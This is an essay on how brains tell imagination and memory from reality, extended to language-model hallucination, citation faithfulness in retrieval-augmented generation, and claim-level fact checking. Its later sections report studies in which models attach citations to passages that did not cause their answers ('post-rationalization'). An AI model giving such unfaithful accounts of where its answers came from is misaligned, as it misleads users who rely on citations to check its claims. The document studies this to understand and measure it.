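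Imagining the perpendicular grating mostly made people less accurate and did not significantly change their criterion, though in the first experiment the difference in criterion between the two kinds of imagery narrowly missed statistical significance. Earlier work strengthens the evidence that people confuse the particular thing they imagine with the particular thing they are looking for. In *Mistaking imagination for reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues (2021) had already found the same specific effect in three experiments, and it did not depend on what people expected to see.

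People's confidence could show whether they know that imagining a grating makes them see gratings that aren't there. If they know, they should trust their "present" answers less while imagining, and their "absent" answers more, because they would be less likely to miss a real grating. If they don't know, they would do the reverse, and feel surer of "present" because the evidence seems stronger.

Dijkstra and colleagues simulated both cases with the values in the next table. People answer "present" when the evidence exceeds the middle value, and are highly confident when it is below the lowest value or above the highest.

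| Condition | Confident "absent" below | "Present" above | Confident "present" above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No imagery | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Imagining the target, no insight | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Imagining the target, full insight | −0.6 | 0 | 1.0 |

On a trial with evidence of 0.9, a person who isn't imagining anything answers "present" but isn't sure. While imagining the grating, a person without insight becomes confident that it is there, whereas a person with full insight remains unsure. Without insight, both confidence cut-offs stay 0.8 from the decision point, but with full insight the upper one is 1.0 away and the lower one 0.6.

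The estimated asymmetry was −0.07 in the first experiment (95% interval −0.33 to 0.22) and −0.14 in the second (−0.44 to 0.15). Both intervals include zero and exclude 0.4. People's confidence shifted along with the error, although the intervals leave room for partial insight.

More conventional tests gave weaker support, and Dijkstra and colleagues call them inconclusive. In the first experiment, the change in confidence was not significant. In the second, people were more confident in their "present" answers when imagining the target than when imagining nothing, but only by about three points on the slider. In both experiments, people also gave those answers faster when imagining the target, and faster answers usually go with higher confidence.

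The confidence ratings separated right answers from wrong ones about as well when people imagined the target as when they imagined nothing. But they didn't show whether the evidence had come from the screen or from the person's own imagination. A mechanism could therefore produce informative confidence ratings without meeting the origin requirement.

A monitor that only compares total strength with a threshold can still meet the origin requirement, because the requirement allows indirect cues such as strength. The participants were judging whether something was on the screen, and a "yes" was wrong when nothing was there.

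At the end, Dijkstra and colleagues asked people whether imagery had influenced them. In the first experiment, 24 of the 51 people who answered thought that it had affected whether they saw a grating, 19 were unsure and 8 thought it had not. In the second, participants used a scale on which 50 meant no effect and 100 meant that imagery had made them much more likely to report a grating. They gave matching imagery an average of 68 and perpendicular imagery 47, which was not reliably different from 50. Both averages agreed with how imagery had actually affected the group's reports.

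But people who thought imagery had affected them more did not, on the whole, show a larger effect (the correlation was 0.12, not significant). This overall insight was also unrelated to their confidence during the task. Dijkstra and colleagues suggest that people may have answered from general knowledge of how imagination works, which would have given them only a general warning, like the feverish person in the reference requirement.

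It is less clear whether people could do better with different instructions. The question "was there a grating on the screen?" could be about what someone saw or about what they believed. In an earlier study of a visual illusion, which Dijkstra and colleagues discuss, Mihali and others explained the illusion to participants and asked separately what they saw and what they believed. Participants corrected for the illusion when reporting their beliefs but not when reporting their experience, and their confidence followed whichever answer they were giving.

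Dijkstra and colleagues also use confidence to address the ambiguity discussed with blindsight, where a change in reports may reflect either experience or just a readiness to say "yes". They take the shift in confidence as evidence that imagery changed what people saw. This is reasonable if people know when they are just more willing to say "yes". But a bias they were unaware of might also raise their confidence, so the shift supports a change in experience without proving it.

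### Prefrontal cortex or visual cortex

Brain imaging offers some evidence for a frontal monitor. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) reanalysed scans of 35 people who had rated how visible a briefly flashed picture was and, in a separate task, how vivid an imagined one was. Both ratings correlated with activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the nearby pre-supplementary motor area and the anterior insula. A classifier trained to distinguish strong from weak experiences in one task was 52% to 53% accurate in the other, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. These areas seem to register the strength of an experience whether it is seen or imagined. A reality threshold would depend on that information, but neither task required people to decide whether anything was real, and Dijkstra and Fleming acknowledge that the activity might reflect attention.

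In a further experiment, published in *Neuron* in 2025, Dijkstra and another group scanned people while they made that decision. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants imagined stripes sloping left or right while they looked at a noisy screen that showed faint stripes half the time, and again they reported stripes more often when these matched what they were imagining. The experiment had only 26 participants, according to Psychmatic's *Your brain has a reality switch and it can be fooled*.

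Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area on the underside of the temporal lobe, predicted whether people judged the stripes to be real, even when they had only imagined them. The researchers call this activity a "reality signal" and think it combines imagery and perception. They propose that the anterior insula then compares the signal with the threshold. Popular Science's *How does your brain know something is real?* reports that both areas were active when people mistook imagined lines for real ones. The article places the anterior insula in the prefrontal cortex, but anatomists usually treat the insula as a separate region, so this result isn't straightforward evidence for a prefrontal monitor.

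Lau welcomed the study in a commentary. Nakamura and Lau (2025), in *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describe the fusiform signals as "monitored by higher brain regions", as Lau's theory requires. The scans fit this description, but they show only that activity in these areas correlates with the judgement. Dijkstra told Scientific American that her group plans to stimulate the fusiform gyrus to see whether this makes things seem more or less real, a test she calls "technically very difficult".

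Scans average over many thousands of cells, so they can't show whether seeing and imagining use the same neurons or separate ones that lie close together. Wadia and colleagues investigated this in an April 2026 paper in *Science*, using recordings from patients with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. According to Particle.news' *Imagining Objects Reactivates Some of the Same Neurons Used to See Them*, the study covered 16 patients and more than 700 neurons, all in the ventral temporal cortex, which includes the fusiform gyrus. Six of the patients also took part in the imagery task.

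The patients first looked at hundreds of pictures so the researchers could work out which visual features each neuron responded to. The patients then closed their eyes and imagined some of the objects. About 40% of the neurons became active again, and according to Caltech's *Imagine That*, the researchers could reconstruct the imagined objects from the activity. This is the most direct evidence so far for a common code, the first of the five requirements.

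Wadia told Michigan Public (*In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path*, 2026) that the neurons "reactivated with roughly equal strength". This may still fit with the idea that imagery is weaker than perception if the threshold applies to activity summed over many neurons, because fewer than half of the neurons took part in imagining. The study wasn't designed to test that.

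Wadia and colleagues also trained a decoder, a program that classifies brain activity, to tell seen objects from imagined ones. It needed only a small number of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex. Fleming and Dijkstra (2026), in *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, conclude that this area contains enough information for reality monitoring, though they say it is unclear what the decoder is detecting. A monitor in the prefrontal cortex could still use this information, because the decoder's success doesn't show which part of the brain, if any, uses it.

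The two prefrontal studies that Michel cites leave the same question open, and they compared seeing with remembering rather than imagining. In their August 2026 paper on why brains need such a monitor, Dijkstra and colleagues still call the use of prefrontal circuits to separate imagination from reality "one possibility".

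## Confabulating patients and errors about where a memory came from

Imagined objects leave memories, so people can confuse imagination with perception long after the event. The encyclopedia entry *Source Monitoring* gives the example of someone who has to decide whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. The psychologists Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye used the term "reality monitoring" for this memory problem around 1980, long before Lau applied it to perception. Gershman calls the perceptual version "reality testing" to distinguish the two.

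### How people work out where a memory came from

Johnson and Raye (1981) and Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) set out the source-monitoring framework. Its central claim is that memories carry no label of their origin, so people have to infer it from clues. According to *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017), memories of real events usually contain more sensory detail and more context, such as the place and time. Memories of imagined events contain more traces of "cognitive operations", the mental work of making something up. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio.

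These differences hold only on average, so they can mislead. People who imagine words in another person's voice are more likely to claim later that they heard the words than people who imagine them in their own voice. Slower reasoning sometimes corrects a quick judgement. For example, someone who remembers a journey may trust the memory more after finding an old train ticket, or doubt it if a companion remembers the day differently.

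The traces of mental work seem particularly useful for identifying where a memory came from. Raye and Johnson (1980), in *Reality monitoring vs discriminating between external sources of memories*, found that people could tell their own contributions from someone else's more easily than they could distinguish two outside sources.

Garrison, Bond and colleagues gave 45 people the standard laboratory test, the word-pair task. On some trials, participants saw or heard a familiar pair such as "Laurel and Hardy". On others, they got only "Laurel and ..." and had to supply the second word. They then said the whole pair, either aloud or silently. After 24 pairs, participants saw the first words of those pairs mixed with 12 new words. For each word, they indicated whether they had perceived its partner, had imagined its partner, or were seeing a new word. They completed eight rounds.

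Participants judged the source more accurately when they had spoken the word pairs aloud. They had particular trouble with words they had supplied themselves after hearing the first word, probably because inner speech resembles a heard voice more than it resembles print. Garrison and colleagues speculate that this may be why people with schizophrenia hear voices more often than they see things that aren't there.

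The typical error is to remember an imagined word as a perceived one. Garrison and colleagues calculated what share of the mistakes on each kind of word were about its source, rather than failures to recognise the word pair, and found a higher share for imagined words. Their measure may exaggerate the difference, because people also recognised more of the imagined pairs (90%, against 83% of the perceived ones, after a correction for guessing). For example, if people assign five out of 100 words of each kind to the wrong source, and forget 10 imagined and 17 perceived ones, source errors make up 5 of 15 mistakes on imagined words (33%) and 5 of 22 on perceived words (23%), although people confused the two sources equally often. Still, many earlier studies found a bias in the same direction.

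One explanation of the bias is that people apply a lax criterion and call a memory real if it has even a little sensory detail. Another is that people expect to remember the effort of making something up, so when they don't, they conclude that the item came from outside.

### Patients who act on old memories

Brain damage can produce much more serious errors. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes two women who held false beliefs that their surroundings did not correct. One was a retired psychiatrist, hospitalized after an aneurysm burst on her anterior communicating artery, a small vessel beneath the frontal lobes. She believed that she was working at the hospital, and she repeatedly left her therapy sessions to see her patients. The other was a young lawyer with limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of brain regions involved in memory. She searched desperately for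 her files because she thought the court was expecting her.

Patients with what Schnider calls "behaviourally spontaneous confabulation" have severe amnesia and don't know the date or where they are. They act on false ideas and justify their actions with stories that seem invented, though most of the ideas can be traced to real experiences, often habits. Korsakoff described the condition more than a century ago, and doctors first observed it in malnourished alcoholics and people with head injuries. Schnider distinguishes it from wrong answers in memory tests, from the false statements that many patients make in conversation, and from rare, fantastic stories that occur in severe confusion, dementia or psychosis.

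Schnider's group developed a test for the tendency to treat an old memory as a present one. They show a person a long series of pictures, some of them repeated, and ask for each one whether it has already appeared in the series. If a kettle appears fifth and again fortieth, the right answers are "no" and then "yes", and the person can get both right just by judging whether the picture feels familiar.

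The experimenters then repeat the test with the same pictures and ask only about repeats within the new run. The right answer is "no" when the kettle first appears in this run, even though the person remembers it from the first run. Every picture is now familiar, so the person has to sense whether the memory belongs to the current run or an earlier one.

Healthy people answer about as quickly as before and make very few errors, even with only a minute between runs. Amnesic patients who don't confabulate also keep up their performance. But patients like the psychiatrist say "yes" to more and more pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. This increase is larger in patients who are more disoriented about time and place, and patients stop confabulating as their performance on the test recovers.

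Schnider concludes that these patients have lost a filter in the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes. The filter normally signals when an activated memory doesn't concern the present, which stops the person from acting on it. In recordings of electrical activity in healthy people's brains, the response to a picture's first appearance in the second run differs from all the others after 200 to 300 milliseconds. Responses to new and repeated pictures in the first run differ only after 400 to 600 milliseconds. Schnider infers that the filter acts before the person recognises what the memory is.

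He thinks the filter developed from extinction, a much older ability to learn that a signal no longer predicts a reward. In monkeys, this part of the cortex contains many neurons that fire when an expected reward fails to arrive. The psychiatrist kept looking for the patients she expected, even though she never found them. In another experiment, amnesic patients had to predict which of two faces would have a target on its nose. Those who confused reality learned the rule as well as the others, but had more trouble switching to the other face when the rule changed.

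Much of this evidence comes from Schnider's own group, and he acknowledges several gaps. Only a minority of people with typical damage to this area remain confused about reality for long, and almost all of those eventually recover. The test may also predict confusion poorly when researchers select patients by the cause of their brain damage without matching them for the severity of their amnesia. Most patients who make false statements in conversation do not have a faulty filter.

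Schnider's "reality filter" separates thoughts that refer to the present from all others, which he calls "fantasy" even when they are accurate memories. It does not separate perceived events from imagined ones. The psychiatrist really had treated patients, so she would have been right to judge that her memory came from perception. Her mistake was to take it as a guide to what she should be doing now. Schnider also reports that tests of source memory have failed to distinguish confabulating patients from other amnesic patients.

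Lau's monitor has to determine both whether a signal comes from outside and whether it concerns the present. Michel's sample verdict, "101 reflects the world as it is right now", is correct only if both are true. The psychiatrist's error resembles a mistake about whether a signal concerns the present, but it affected what she believed and did. She went looking for patients, but Schnider does not report that she saw any who weren't there.

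### A fold in the medial prefrontal cortex

Research on memory for perceived and imagined events points to another part of the frontal lobes, the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the middle of the forehead. Gershman suggests that his discriminator is located there. The paracingulate sulcus, a fold in this region, varies greatly in length, and some people lack it on one or both sides.

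*A specific brain structural basis for individual differences in reality monitoring* (Buda, Fornito and colleagues, 2011) compared healthy people who differed in this way. According to Medical Xpress' *Keeping track of reality* (2011), those without the fold on either side were worse at remembering whether they had seen or imagined the second word of a pair, and whether they or the experimenter had read the pair aloud. The reading was real in both cases, so the fold seems to matter for more than separating the real from the imagined.

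Garrison, Fernyhough and colleagues (2015), in *Paracingulate sulcus morphology is associated with hallucinations in the human brain*, measured the fold in 79 patients with schizophrenia who had hallucinated, 34 who never had and 40 healthy people. Its total length over both hemispheres averaged 19.2 mm shorter in the patients who had hallucinated than in the other patients. It made no difference whether they had heard voices or had only other kinds of hallucination.

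The odds of hallucinating were 19.9% higher (95% interval 3% to 42%) for each centimetre shorter the fold was in the left hemisphere. This is a small change for any one patient. About 70% of patients in the sample had hallucinated, and 19.9% higher odds would raise that to about 74%. The statistical model classified 70.8% of patients correctly, but labelling every patient as having hallucinated would have been correct for 69.9%.

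Garrison and Fernyhough's team had no measure of source memory in these patients, so their study links the fold to hallucinations but does not show that poor reality monitoring connects the two. In *Neuroanatomical correlates of reality monitoring in patients with schizophrenia and auditory hallucinations*, Perret, Lavallé and colleagues (2021) tested source memory in 35 patients. According to a later paper by some of the same researchers, a shorter fold went with poorer reality monitoring.

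That later paper, *The neural signature of reality-monitoring* (Lavallé, Brunelin and colleagues, 2023), is a meta-analysis of nine brain-imaging studies with a total of 172 healthy participants. It compared brain activity when people remembered items they had produced themselves with activity when they remembered items from outside. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active for self-produced items, but only at a lenient statistical threshold that did not correct for the many places tested. With the correction, the only remaining difference was in the fibres that run forward from the thalamus.

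Nine studies may be too few to detect a real effect. Lavallé and colleagues also left out studies that examined only preselected regions, and those studies provided much of the earlier evidence that the medial prefrontal cortex is involved. They cite better evidence that the area plays a causal role, from experiments in which people's reality monitoring improved when researchers stimulated it.

The three lines of research concern different judgements, and so far they point to different places in the brain.

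| Mechanism | Question | Example of an error | Proposed location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptual reality monitoring | Does this signal come from the world now? | Reporting imagined stripes as real | Lateral prefrontal cortex, perhaps with the anterior insula |
| Source monitoring in memory | Did I perceive this or imagine it? | Remembering a self-supplied "Hardy" as a word on the screen | Anterior medial prefrontal cortex |
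| Schnider's filter | Does this memory concern the present? | Leaving therapy to see patients from a former job | Posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex |

### Do language models confabulate?

An invented court citation resembles a patient's confabulation. It is fluent, specific and as sincere in tone as a correct citation, and nothing in its wording suggests doubt. The psychiatrist also seems to have had no doubt that patients were waiting for her.

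Evidence is mixed on whether patients make things up to fill gaps in their memory, as people who draw this comparison often assume. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites studies in which patients did not confabulate when asked questions that healthy people answer with "I don't know", such as what they did on March 13, 1985. Schnider accepts that gap-filling explains some of the false statements patients make in conversation, but he found no link between gap-filling and the kind of confabulation that patients act on.

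DeepSeek-V3, by contrast, kept guessing at a birthday instead of declining to answer. In this respect, some language models fit the popular idea of confabulation better than the patients do. The difference may be temporary, because developers can train models to decline more often.

A deeper difference is that the psychiatrist was drawing on her own experiences. She had worked with real patients for years but placed that work in the wrong period of her life. A language model never witnessed the court cases in its training text, and pretraining doesn't store each passage as an event with a time and place. It slightly adjusts the same weights for every passage.

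The lack of a label for experienced events doesn't distinguish language models from people, since human memories have no such label either, according to Johnson and her colleagues. But human memories do keep clues to their origin, because perceiving and imagining leave different traces. In pretraining, a model receives both law reports and novels as tokens to predict. It may learn to tell legal writing from fiction by the wording, but this would not tell it which content it had received and which it had produced itself. The text in a model's context is a closer parallel, because some of it comes from the user and some from the model, and researchers have tested whether models can tell which is which.

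### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, argue that chatbots neither lie nor hallucinate when they produce falsehoods. They prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt explains that a liar misrepresents the facts or his own beliefs, while a bullshitter, whose statements may well be true, misrepresents what he is up to.

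Hicks and colleagues distinguish two senses of the word. The weaker sense requires only indifference to truth, and they think chatbots clearly meet it. The stronger sense also requires an intention to mislead people about what one is doing. They are less sure that this sense applies, because they doubt that chatbots have intentions. They repeat this reservation in a *Correction* to the paper.

Their proposal has the advantage of covering correct output too. If a model cites one real case and one invented case, it produces both the same way, by predicting tokens. "Hallucination" and "confabulation" can suggest that something unusual happens only when the output is false. Hicks and colleagues also object to "hallucination" on practical grounds, because metaphors influence how policymakers and the public understand a new technology.

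One reply is that "bullshit" is as much a psychological metaphor as the words it would replace. Frankfurt's bullshitter could care about the truth but doesn't, whereas a thermometer can't care, and we don't call it a bullshitter. Hicks and colleagues could answer that thermometers don't produce sentences, while developers design chatbots to write text that looks like a statement of fact. That is fair, but it directs much of the accusation at the developers rather than the model.

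A second reply is that models differ in how closely their output depends on the information they have. GPT-6 Astra had a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor and was more accurate. If a model answers mostly when it is right and otherwise declines, "indifferent to truth" describes its behaviour poorly, even if the model doesn't care about truth as a person does.

"Confabulation" avoids suggesting that the model perceives anything, and in clinical use it implies no intent to deceive. But it suggests a memory disorder, and some AI researchers already use it as a narrower technical term for arbitrary wrong answers that change when the question is repeated.

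The term "bullshit" leaves out where a claim came from, which matters for a comparison with the brain's monitors. A salesman with intact source monitoring may know exactly which of his claims he read in the brochure and which he made up, and still not care whether any of them are true.

### Which failure an invented citation resembles

Among Schnider's kinds of confabulation, the invented citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348" is closest to the wrong items that patients produce in memory tests, which he finds occur independently of any confusion about reality. The model produced the draft containing the citation from text, so it had no sensory signal to misclassify. The error is also unlike a failure of Schnider's filter, in which patients apply real memories at the wrong time, because no ruling of that name ever began on that page. Citing a real decision as current law after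 a higher court had overturned it would be more like the psychiatrist's error.

The best match is the common error in the word-pair task, in which someone supplies "Hardy" and later remembers reading it. The model likewise supplied a page number, which the draft presented as a matter of record. However, the person in the experiment judges where a memory came from and gets it wrong, while generating text one token at a time doesn't require any such judgement. If training hasn't produced a mechanism for making that judgement inside the network, the monitor was missing rather than faulty. The database look-up that caught the invented citation didn't replace this monitor, because it tested whether the ruling existed and not where the page number had come from.

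## Whether an answer is true and whether the evidence produced it

Suppose a lawyer gives a language model a memo about a court ruling and asks which page of its volume the ruling begins on. The correct answer is 348. The model's answer may be true or false, and either way it may or may not come from the memo, so there are four cases.

| | The memo produced the answer | Something else produced it |
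|---|---|---|
| **True** | The memo has the right page, and the model copies 348 from it. | The model learned the page in training, or guesses luckily, and would have answered 348 without the memo. |
| **False** | The memo has a misprint, and the model copies 384 from it. | The memo has no page number, and the model makes up 412. |

The invented answer, 412, is false and did not come from the evidence, which may be why people so easily confuse whether an answer is true with where it came from. The two false answers need different remedies, because correcting the memo gets rid of 384 but not 412.

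Checking the answer against the memo tests whether the memo supports it, but can't identify the answer's origin either. The misprinted memo supports 384, and a correct memo supports 348 even if the model recalled the number from training. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) distinguish "Could this source support the claim?" from "Did this source cause the claim?"

### A perfect truth detector as a judge of origin

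Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a document in its context, and we know whether each answer is true and where it came from.

| | From the document | From memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 25 | 85 |
| False | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

A perfect truth detector accepts the 85 true answers and rejects the other 15, so its AUROC for truth is 1. If a developer used the same verdicts to decide whether each answer came from the document, the detector would accept 60 of the 65 answers that did (92%), but also 25 of the 35 that came from memory (71%). Its AUROC for origin, counting ties as half, would be only 0.60. A perfect origin detector would do badly at detecting truth, accepting five false answers and rejecting 25 true ones.

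These figures depend on how accurate the model's memory is. If only 2 of the 35 answers from memory had been true, the truth detector would have accepted 6% of them and could have seemed excellent at detecting origin. If 33 had been true, it would have accepted 94% of them, slightly more than the share of document-based answers it accepted. Obscure test questions can therefore make a truth detector look like an origin detector, but this effect weakens as models learn more and answer more of the questions correctly from memory.

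### Veridical hallucination

Philosophers of perception have studied the human equivalent of a correct answer that the evidence didn't produce. In an example from *The Causal Theory of Perception* (Grice, 1961), it looks to someone as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there is one. But an expert is causing the impression by stimulating the person's cortex, and it would continue if someone took the clock away. Grice thinks we would deny that this person sees the clock, because the clock plays no part in producing the impression.

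An object can also cause an impression without being seen. A hidden torch affects how the object it lights up looks, but someone looking at that object doesn't see the torch. Grice therefore requires the object to cause the impression in the way that a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand, and he leaves it to specialists to explain how that happens.

Lewis (1980), in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision*, discusses a wizard who casts a spell on the man in front of him. The spell makes the man hallucinate at random, and the hallucination happens to match the scene before him, which includes the wizard. The scene has caused a matching experience, yet the man does not see it. Lewis calls this a veridical, or truthful, hallucination. By contrast, he thinks a blind person could see with a prosthetic eye made of a camera, a computer and electrodes, although it works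 quite differently from a natural eye.

For Lewis, seeing depends on how the experience would have changed if the scene had been different. Someone who sees would have had a different, matching experience for each of many other scenes. If the wizard had worn another robe, the man's hallucination would not have changed to match it, so the actual match is "a lucky accident". Lewis allows borderline cases because the range of scenes and the closeness of the match are matters of degree.

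His test applies to the memo. The case name in the memo might prompt the model to recall 348 from training. The memo would then have helped cause the answer, much as the wizard helped cause the hallucination. One could check this by replacing the 348 in the memo with other numbers and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

Two of Lewis's harder cases also have counterparts in language models. In one, a computer predicts a man's random hallucinations from his brain activity and projects matching pictures onto a screen in front of him. Both the pictures and his experience depend on his earlier brain states, so the pictures always agree with his experience but don't cause it. Similarly, a model's answer may agree with a retrieved Wikipedia passage because developers trained the model on the same article.

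In the other, a person's eyes work normally, but a "censor" would produce exactly the same experience if the scene changed. Lewis counts this as hallucination because the person cannot tell scenes apart by sight, though he concedes that it is tempting to call it seeing. The counterpart is a model that reads 348 in the memo but would have recalled 348 if the memo had contained any other number. The memo produced the answer, but changing the memo would not change the answer, so an experimenter who relied on such changes would wrongly conclude that the answer came from memory.

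People without philosophical training don't all share Grice's judgements. In a survey by Roberts, Allen and Schmidtke (*Folk intuitions about the causal theory of perception*), 68 participants, mostly students, rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed that they would see an object. When a mirror hid a pillar and reflected an identical one, the average rating for seeing the hidden pillar was 2.1. The average was 4.4 for a case like Grice's clock, in which a scientist stimulates the brain. A quarter of participants chose 1 in that case, but the next most common answer was 10. This casts doubt on the claim that causation is part of what "see" means, but an experience that merely matches an object still differs from one that the object caused, whichever of them people call seeing.

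### Which property the reality monitor tracks

Theorists usually define reality monitoring by where a signal comes from, as Dijkstra and colleagues do. But Michel's sample verdict, that a signal "reflects the world as it is right now", could also be true of a daydream that happens to match the world.

There is an evolutionary argument that reality monitoring exists to give an animal true beliefs. An animal benefits from believing that a predator is nearby when one is, and knowing what caused its neural activity is useful only if it helps the animal form such beliefs. On this view, a signal's origin is only a cue to its accuracy, because signals from the world are usually accurate and imagined ones usually aren't. A mechanism that reached the same beliefs from other cues would do the same job, and a perfect truth detector would do it better.

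However, a mechanism can have the function of tracking a cue. People install smoke alarms because of fires, but the alarms detect smoke. An alarm set off by burnt toast has worked properly even though there is no fire, while one set off by steam has failed. Similarly, evolution might have favoured the reality monitor because it leads to true beliefs, even though its function is to sort signals by origin. The monitor could hardly check whether signals are true directly, since a second look at the world would only supply another signal to sort.

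Cases where truth and origin differ mostly support this reply. Two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them. A monitor of origin should accept that signal because it comes from the world, but a monitor of truth should reject it because its content is false, at least if it could use the measurement. In the opposite case, a person is certain and right about the wallpaper behind their head but doesn't experience seeing it. The edge of the visual field supports the reply less well. If the brain simulates detail there and the monitor accepts it, as Gershman proposes, the monitor is mistaken about the origin, though the resulting belief is usually true.

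Some of the monitor's apparent errors don't show whether it tracks truth or origin. In motion-induced blindness, a bright yellow disc disappears when it stays still on a rotating grid of blue crosses. Michel suggests that the monitor discards the disc because it behaves like a blind spot, which also stays put while the scene moves. The disc is there and its light reaches the eye, so rejecting it is a mistake about both truth and origin.

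In Dijkstra and Fleming's experiment with faint gratings, more people correctly called the grating real when it matched what they were imagining. If truth were the only test, imagination would have improved their reality monitoring. In Dijkstra and Fleming's model, someone whose imagery passes the reality threshold only when the signal from the grating is added would not have reported a grating on a blank screen. That person's report depends on whether the grating is there, as Lewis requires. Someone whose imagery passes the threshold alone would report a grating either way, and so is right by luck when there is one.

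The second person will be wrong on every blank trial in which their imagery is equally strong. So even if the ultimate benefit is true beliefs, the monitor should favour signals that depend on the world over signals that happen to be right. This supports keeping origin among the five requirements, although anyone who defines a mechanism's function by its ultimate benefit will still prefer truth.

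### Citations added after the answer

In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot's citations show where its answers came from, as readers naturally assume. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected it. If a model recalls from training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then finds and cites a passage that agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful, which they call "post-rationalization". By their definition, citing the memo for the misprinted 384 would be faithful, even though the answer is false.

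They tested Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents, on real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After the model answered, they took a short phrase it had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of another passage and asked again. The phrase alone supports nothing, so a model that cited passages for their content should have ignored the change.

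The phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. In those answers, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. Wallat and colleagues call the test preliminary, partly because it assumes that the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

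The test also lacked a control for how often the model would have cited these passages without the added phrase. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added this control when they repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one set of questions, the model cited passages it had already used for something else in 58 of 69 cases with the phrase and in all 69 without it. Counting any citation of such a passage is therefore misleading. When they counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

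For relevant but uncited passages, the control rate is zero, because removing the phrase restores the original input and answer. The model cited these passages, once altered, for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of statements on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates are far below 57%, but subtracting a control rate of zero can't explain the difference. The two studies used different models, prompts and scoring.

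One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article was still in its context.

This doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the article may have produced the name while some other process chose the citation. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model might have been following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the words now appeared in the cartoon summary. Either way, the citation changed while the answer stayed the same, so the citation is poor evidence of where the answer came from.

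Rewarding true answers doesn't seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with rewards for correct final answers. None was detectably better than the original, and one was three points worse on the web-based questions. The study could have missed improvements of less than about seven points, and the agents read fixed passages instead of searching as they had in training.

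Van Dort and Heuss looked inside another model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for the process that chooses citations. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document containing the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then swapped activations between the two runs to see which ones changed the model's tendency to begin a citation. Swapping those at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove this tendency, although the question was the same in both runs. Those activations seem to encode whether the name also occurs in the document.

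Activations at the answer itself mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected. When they amplified by 20% the components that promote citation, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously omitted, and its answers barely changed. They conclude that the model can choose a citation by matching names, in parallel with producing the answer. Their evidence comes from one small model and mostly simple questions, so it doesn't show how common this is. But a citation chosen by matching names would appear after "Kampala" whether the model had read the answer in the document or recalled it from training.

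## Checking answers against retrieved documents

A document check cannot show where an answer came from, but it can catch many false ones, and it works on any text, even if nobody has access to the model that wrote it. Suppose a language model writes this paragraph about the guitarist George Harrison:

"George Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles. His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music*. It came out in November 1968, when he was 25 years old, and it reached number one in Britain."

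### From a paragraph to a score

A typical checker first has a language model split the paragraph into claims that each state one fact and make sense alone. For example, the model has to rewrite "He was 25 years old" as "Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out".

A search program then searches a collection such as Wikipedia for passages relevant to each claim. It may rank passages by the words they share with the claim or by how close they are in meaning, as measured by a neural network, and many systems combine the two rankings. Suppose the program returns a passage that gives Harrison's dates of birth and death, describes him as the Beatles' lead guitarist, and names his first solo album and its month of release.

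The checker next tests whether a retrieved passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. An entailment model scores the pair, and the checker counts the claim as supported if the score exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

| Claim | What the passage contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison was the lead guitarist of the Beatles | The same fact | Supported |
| His first solo album was *Wonderwall Music* | The same fact | Supported |
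| The album came out in November 1968 | The same fact | Supported |
| He was 25 when it came out | His date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the month of release | Supported, after a subtraction |
| It reached number one in Britain | Nothing about the charts | Unsupported |

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, combine such verdicts into a measure called factual precision:

factual precision = supported claims / all claims = 4/5 = 0.8

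To score a model, they average this figure over its responses, leaving out refusals. *HalluScan* (2026) still uses the ratio and subtracts it from 1 to get a hallucination score, which would be 0.2 here. Factual precision describes a text, so it differs from a detector's precision.

The fifth claim fails because the passage doesn't mention the charts. It would also have failed if the album really had reached number one.

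### What the main methods require

Automating a test of support requires first defining support. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) give a definition that human raters can apply: a passage P supports a sentence s if an ordinary hearer would agree that "According to P, s". They deliberately exclude whether s is true and leave the quality of the source to a separate evaluation.

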